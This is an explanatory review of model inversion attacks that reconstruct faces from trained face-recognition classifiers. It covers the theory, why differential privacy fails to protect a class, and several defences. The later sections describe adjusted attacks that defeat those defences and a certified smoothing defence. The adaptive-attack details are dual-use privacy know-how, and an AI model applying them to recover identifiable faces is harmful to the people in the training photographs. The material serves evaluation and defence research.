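$$U_f(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\left[\log p_f(c \mid x)\right] - \log p_f(c)$$

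where the average runs over real pictures of $c$. It measures how much more probable the right name becomes, on a logarithmic scale, once the classifier has the picture. The attacker uses Bayes' rule to turn the classifier into an estimate of what $c$'s pictures look like:

$$p_f(x \mid c) = \frac{p_f(c \mid x)\, p(x)}{p_f(c)}$$

Putting this estimate into the KL divergence from the true distribution gives

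$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid c) \,\|\, p_f(x \mid c)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid c) \,\|\, p(x)\big) - U_f(c)$$

Only the last term depends on the classifier, so of two classifiers, the one with the higher predictive power for $c$ always gives the closer estimate.

For a classifier of 40 equally common people who never look alike, the first term on the right is $\log 40$, or 3.69. If the classifier's average confidence in $c$ is 1/40, the right-hand side equals its average cross-entropy on $c$'s pictures. The gap is then 0.01 for a classifier that gives each of those pictures a confidence of 0.99, 0.69 for one that gives 0.5, and 3.69 for one that ignores the picture and always gives 1/40.

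The proof is sound, but it assumes that the attacker knows $p(x)$, the density of pictures of everyone on the list. That density already includes the target's face, so the attacker needs the classifier only to pick it out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can estimate the density well from public photographs, but these show other people. In the two-pixel example, a prior with the wrong centre left an error that no score could correct, however accurate the classifier. The theorem also concerns the whole distribution that an attacker could compute in principle, whereas a real attacker follows gradients and may get stuck. A defence that leaves predictive power intact can therefore still stop a real attacker, even though it can't stop the ideal one.

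Predictive power here means log-likelihood on new pictures, not accuracy. An overconfident classifier can have high accuracy but poor log-likelihood, because each confident mistake lowers the log-likelihood a lot. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that linked inversion to overfitting. In that work, the attacker already knows how pictures and labels are related in general and wants a fact about one particular training set. An attacker in Zhang and colleagues' setting who knew that much would have nothing left to find out.

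Experiments testing the theorem compared classifiers trained with more or fewer pictures per class, with and without dropout (switching off random units during training), and with and without batch normalisation. Predictive power was measured as the drop in test accuracy when the sensitive part of the picture was missing. Attacks generally worked better on the more predictive models, across network designs.

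### Why differential privacy does not hide a class

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical guarantee of privacy for training data. Removing any one record can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small failure probability $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Engineers achieve this in a neural network by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise at every training step.

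Zhang and colleagues could not train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they used handwritten digits. They trained small networks on the digits 0 to 4 with five privacy settings, from no noise to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and gave the attacker a generator trained on 5 to 9. The attacker also had each target picture with its centre covered, and had to fill in the gap. At every setting, their attack, GMI, did better than filling the gap from public data alone. Strengthening the guarantee by lowering $\varepsilon$ from about 1 to 0.1 raised attack accuracy. They suggest that limiting what a network learns from each picture may make it rely more on features that the whole class shares, which an inversion attack needs.

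A differential privacy guarantee covers one record, but a class contains many. A person in FaceScrub has about 64 training photographs. If each photograph has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for all 64 together is $\varepsilon = 64$, which allows their presence in the training set to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

The owner could instead treat all of one person's photographs as a single record. If someone replaced them with a stranger's and retrained the 40-face classifier, it would name the original person correctly about once in 40 tries. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee means that the classifier trained on the real photographs can name that person correctly at most about $e/40$, or 7%, of the time. A guarantee strong enough to hide the person would also prevent the classifier from recognising them.

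Training with weak noise lowers attack accuracy on faces, but gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. In *Robust Privacy*, researchers at 360 AI Security Lab ran the label-only attack BREP-MI against a recogniser of 1,000 celebrities. The attack succeeded 73% of the time without protection. A little noise in training cut this to 44%, with the recogniser 97.3% accurate, and more noise cut it to 17%, with the recogniser 61.7% accurate. The values of $\varepsilon$ ran from 3 million to 115 million, too large for the formal bound to be meaningful. The researchers also changed the network's normalisation layers to make private training possible, which may account for part of the drop in attack success.

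### Two ways to weaken the score term

The attacker supplies the prior, so the owner of a classifier can only change the score term. The owner can limit what the attacker sees by rounding confidences or returning only labels, but this does nothing against an attacker who has the weights. Defences against these white-box attacks change the training or architecture instead.

Some of them aim to leave less information about the photographs in the classifier:

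- MID (2020) adds a layer of 1,024 numbers just before the logits and penalises an estimate of how much information the features carry about the input.
- BiDO (2022) penalises a measure of dependence between the photographs and the features inside the network. It rewards the same measure between the features and the labels, so that the classifier stays accurate.
- TL-DMI (2024) starts from a network trained on public pictures, freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs.

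Others leave the information in place and spoil the gradient that the attacker follows:

- Negative label smoothing (2024) makes the classifier overconfident, which makes the search's gradients unstable.
- RoLSS (2024) removes a skip connection. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, which gives the gradient a short path back to the pixels. RoLSS cuts this path in the last stage of the network, and a milder version, RoLSS-SSF, keeps a fifth of it.
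- Trap-MID (2024) trains the classifier to assign a person's name to any picture that contains a certain hidden pattern. The search then tends to find the pattern, which raises the score more easily than a face does.

Torp, Smith and Breuer of Dartmouth College tested all of these in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. The figures are for ResNet-152 attacked with PPA, and each cell gives test accuracy, then attack accuracy.

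| Defence | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8%, 88.2% | 83.8%, 49.7% |
| MID | 95.0%, 39.1% | 80.2%, 47.4% |
| BiDO | 92.8%, 78.0% | 74.7%, 36.2% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1%, 19.0% | 68.8%, 8.0% |
| Negative smoothing | 90.6%, 16.0% | 80.5%, 34.0% |
| RoLSS | 88.6%, 47.4% | 53.7%, 4.6% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9%, 34.3% | 42.8%, 3.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6%, 40.1% | 84.8%, 33.0% |

Less accurate classifiers leak less even without a defence, so a defence should be compared with an undefended classifier of similar accuracy. The Dartmouth team stopped training an undefended network on FaceScrub early, at a test accuracy of 91.7%, and attack accuracy against it was 63%. At about the same test accuracy, BiDO leaked more than this and TL-DMI leaked far less. On CelebA, RoLSS made the classifier wrong nearly half the time, so its low attack accuracy is hardly a success. A defence's settings matter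 too. When TL-DMI froze five layers instead of six, the classifier's accuracy on CelebA recovered to 81%, but attack accuracy rose from 8% to 28%.

### Dependence, memorised labels and missing pixels

The Dartmouth team doubts that the information-limiting defences work for the reason their inventors give. Their first experiment measured HSIC, the quantity that BiDO penalises. HSIC is large when photographs that are similar as inputs also have similar features. In the undefended ResNet-152 it was between 71.7 and 72.7 at the four points measured. With BiDO it was slightly higher, at 73.6 to 73.7. TL-DMI and negative smoothing, the two defences with the lowest attack accuracy on FaceScrub, hardly changed it. When the team retrained BiDO with a much smaller penalty and no reward term, HSIC fell below 10 at three of the four points, but attack accuracy was still 82%.

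This is good evidence that lowering HSIC does not protect a class, but weaker evidence about information in general. BiDO's HSIC was 73.68 at three different depths of the network, which may mean that the estimate had reached its ceiling and could no longer reflect differences. At the last of the four points, nearest the logits, HSIC stayed at 72 even in the retrained model.

In another experiment, the team shuffled the names on all the training photographs, so that each "person" became a random mixture of people. The network memorised 99.6% of the labels but classified only 0.1% of new photographs correctly. PPA failed against this network. In FaceNet's feature space, its reconstructions were on average 1.25 away from the nearest training photograph of their class, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary network.

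The team concludes that rote memorisation does not cause leakage under inversion. This is right for this kind of attack, and GMI's theorem predicts it, since a network trained on shuffled labels has no predictive power on new pictures. But a class that mixes dozens of people has no typical face to recover, so the experiment leaves open whether an attack designed to extract single examples could recover the memorised photographs.

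In the most surprising experiment, the team trained a layer to learn which pixel positions matter for recognition, then blanked all the others in every training photograph. For ResNet-152 this removed 97.8% of the pixels. A new network trained on what remained had a test accuracy of 91.0%. The PPA attack reached 59% against it, compared with 63% against the early-stopped network trained on complete photographs. With IF-GMI the figures were 86% and 89%. Blanking pixels protected the smaller ResNet-18 more, lowering the figure by 7 points under PPA and 10 under IF-GMI, so the team's description of "no significant privacy increase" fits the larger network better.

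The attack did not recover the deleted pixels, although the team describes the result as reconstruction of unseen data. The remaining 2.2% of a 224-by-224 picture is about 1,100 pixels, roughly a 33-by-33 thumbnail, and people can recognise faces at that size. The classifier could learn each person's proportions and colouring from these pixels. The generator, trained on 70,000 complete faces, filled the gaps with skin and hair. A scar that lay entirely among the deleted pixels could appear in the reconstruction only by luck.

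The team partly agrees. They point out that inversion gives a likeness of a class rather than a pixel-by-pixel copy, and they credit the generator's prior for that likeness. They criticise a family of theoretical guarantees that put a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate of the training data. The limit is infinite for the deleted pixels, but it doesn't apply to estimates that use prior knowledge, which an inversion attacker relies on for most of the picture. The guarantee is therefore true but of little use to the person in the photograph.

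### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

The Dartmouth team's explanation starts from adversarial examples. Networks pick up faint patterns, called non-robust features, that help to identify a class in new photographs, although people can't see them and tiny changes to the pixels destroy them. A classifier that relies on these features can be accurate, but changing an image to raise its score produces faint patterns rather than a nose or a jaw. The team suspects that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI push networks towards such features by accident.

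To test this, they measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly after an attacker has changed every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The usual limit is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 grey levels out of 255. None of these networks withstood changes that large, so the team used much smaller ones. At 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level, the undefended ResNet-152 classified 90% of FaceScrub pictures correctly, and the one with TL-DMI classified none correctly.

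They then fitted a regression that predicts attack accuracy from test accuracy and from robust accuracy at three sizes of input change. On 18 models, undefended or with one of these three defences, its pseudo-R² was 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit. Test accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. In this regression, lowering attack accuracy by one point goes with a loss of 0.3 points of robust accuracy at a change of 0.0025. At 0.0005 the loss is 5.4 points, but the uncertainty runs from 3 to 58. As the team expected, the gradient-spoiling defences did not fit the pattern.

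A correlation over 18 models can't show cause, so they built a training method that deliberately favours non-robust features. Anti-adversarial training, or AT-AT, minimises

$$L(x, y) + \omega \min_{\delta} L(x + \delta, y')$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy, $y$ is the right name and $y'$ a randomly chosen wrong one. (The paper writes λ for $\omega$.) At each step, the program takes a photograph of, say, Anna and looks for an invisible change $\delta$ that makes the network call it Ben. It then trains the network to call the altered picture Ben. The picture still looks like Anna, so the network can only fit the new label by relying on the invisible pattern. The first term keeps it accurate on ordinary photographs.

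The team trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, five with the extra term and five without. Attack accuracy fell from 84% without the term to 6.5% with it. The defended network in the main comparison had a test accuracy of 93.9%, two points below the undefended one, which is a smaller drop than most other defences cause. Attack accuracy stayed between 5% and 10% as $\omega$ varied from 0.01 to 0.15.

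AT-AT makes the network less robust to small changes in its input. When the permitted change was 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of a grey level, AT-AT's robust accuracy was 12%, against 96% for the undefended network. Anyone with the weights could make such a recogniser mistake one person for another almost at will, which is a serious flaw in a system that controls a door or a bank account.

### Attacks adjusted to the defence

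Many defences against adversarial examples looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Smith and colleagues at Dartmouth applied this lesson to inversion by replacing PPA's Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, with or without negative smoothing, and raising the learning rate tenfold. The table gives attack accuracy against ResNet-152 models, first for the standard attack and then for the best of the three versions. MIDRE (2025) defends a model by training it on photographs with random patches erased.

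| Target model | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% → 87.6% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% → 63.1% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
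| AT-AT | 5.8% → 5.8% | 4.9% → 5.5% |

For defences other than AT-AT, measured leakage on FaceScrub rose by factors ranging from 1.16 (BiDO) to 6.59 (negative smoothing). Trap-MID now leaks more on FaceScrub than the undefended network appeared to leak under the standard attack. On CelebA, attack accuracy is higher with MID than with no defence. However, negative smoothing still halves attack accuracy on CelebA, and TL-DMI halves it on FaceScrub.

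The inventors of negative smoothing had tried a higher learning rate and cross-entropy separately, but not together. Neither change requires special knowledge of the defence, so a more determined attacker might do better. However, Smith and colleagues use the evaluator's results to pick the best of three attacks, which a real attacker couldn't do.

When Smith and colleagues tried the changes with IF-GMI on FaceScrub, the changed settings beat the standard ones for only three of 13 target models. The gain for negative smoothing was again large, from 9% to 53%. IF-GMI with its standard settings already reached 63% against Trap-MID, so part of that defence's apparent strength was specific to PPA. To find out how exposed a classifier is, its owner would have to run several attacks with several settings and go by the most successful one.

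### How well robustness predicts leakage

Smith and colleagues also used the new measurements to test whether the link with robustness holds beyond the original defences. They trained or collected 32 further models, with the gradient-spoiling defences, MIDRE, MixUp and two strengths of adversarial training. When they applied the published regression unchanged to these models, the pseudo-R² dropped from 0.952 to 0.317. The typical error was 34 percentage points, which makes the predictions nearly useless.

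They then refitted the regression on 16 models of the original kinds and used it to predict the other 32. In each row of the table, they measured leakage differently.

| Attack and evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the 32 new models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Best of three attacks, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard attack, adversarially trained evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
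| Best of three attacks, adversarially trained evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

Refitting alone accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740, so the fair comparison is between 0.598 and 0.740. The better measurements help, but most of that gain comes from an evaluator trained by the same method as the robust models, and that evaluator may favour them.

The regression is also unstable. In the original fit, test accuracy had no clear effect. In the new fits with the standard evaluator it has a large one, and robustness to the smallest changes now predicts less leakage, where it used to predict more. Such shifts are expected when a regression is fitted to a few models with several correlated predictors. With an error of 16 points, a model with a predicted attack accuracy of 50% could easily have a true one of 35% or 65%. Robust accuracy can serve as a warning sign that doesn't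 depend on any particular inversion attack, but it can't replace running the attacks.

A plausible reason for the link is that a robust network responds to visible features, so its gradient points towards changes that a face generator can make. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* found slightly more leakage from models trained to have such gradients. But when Smith and colleagues predicted leakage from the alignment measured during the attack, the pseudo-R² on the new models was only 0.085. Trap-MID had the lowest alignment of all their ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub, at 0.011, but still leaked 87% under the adjusted attack.

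Nobody has yet shown a practical defence that resists adjusted attacks while keeping the classifier both accurate and robust. Smith and colleagues leave open whether one can exist. AT-AT did survive the adjusted attacks, but so far only its inventors have tried to break it.

### A certified defence

A proof would end the cycle of defences and adjusted attacks, provided that it covered the right thing. The defence in *Robust Privacy* comes with one. It uses randomised smoothing, in which the service adds random noise to copies of each submitted picture, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, mathematicians can prove that no picture within a distance $R$ would get a different one:

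$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Someone who sees only the returned label can't distinguish the submitted picture from any other within that distance, except with a small probability that depends on the certificate's confidence level.

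Against BREP-MI, smoothing with 100 copies per query worked much better than private training. At $\sigma = 0.03$, attack accuracy fell from 73% to 44% and the classifier lost no accuracy. At 0.05, attack accuracy fell to 21% and the classifier's to 98.4%. At 0.08, they fell to 8% and 81.6%. A simpler defence, returning a random wrong label 5% of the time, left attack accuracy at 71%. The unprotected classifier got all 1,000 test pictures right, which is so unusual for a recogniser of 1,000 celebrities that the pictures may well come from its training data. The true loss of classifier accuracy could therefore be larger.

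The certificate does not explain these results. It protects the submitted picture, which in an inversion attack is the attacker's own. The service also returned a label for every query without checking whether the certificate held. The certified distance is also tiny. With 100 copies and a confidence of 99%, $R$ can't exceed about $1.7\sigma$, or 0.17 at the strongest setting. Spread over the 12,288 numbers of a 64-by-64 colour picture, that is less than half a grey level each. BREP-MI searches a generator's latent space, and each probe produces a visibly different face, far outside that distance. The attack presumably failed because averaging over noise also changed the labels of many generated faces further away.

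An attacker who has the weights can leave out the noise and attack the underlying classifier directly. One who sees only labels can train a surrogate on them, as LOKT does. *Robust Privacy* tested smoothing against that kind of copying on a classifier of ten kinds of objects, where it seemed to help at least partly by making the original classifier worse. The paper says its method isn't meant to prevent copying. It did not test LOKT, which was the stronger label-only attack in earlier comparisons.
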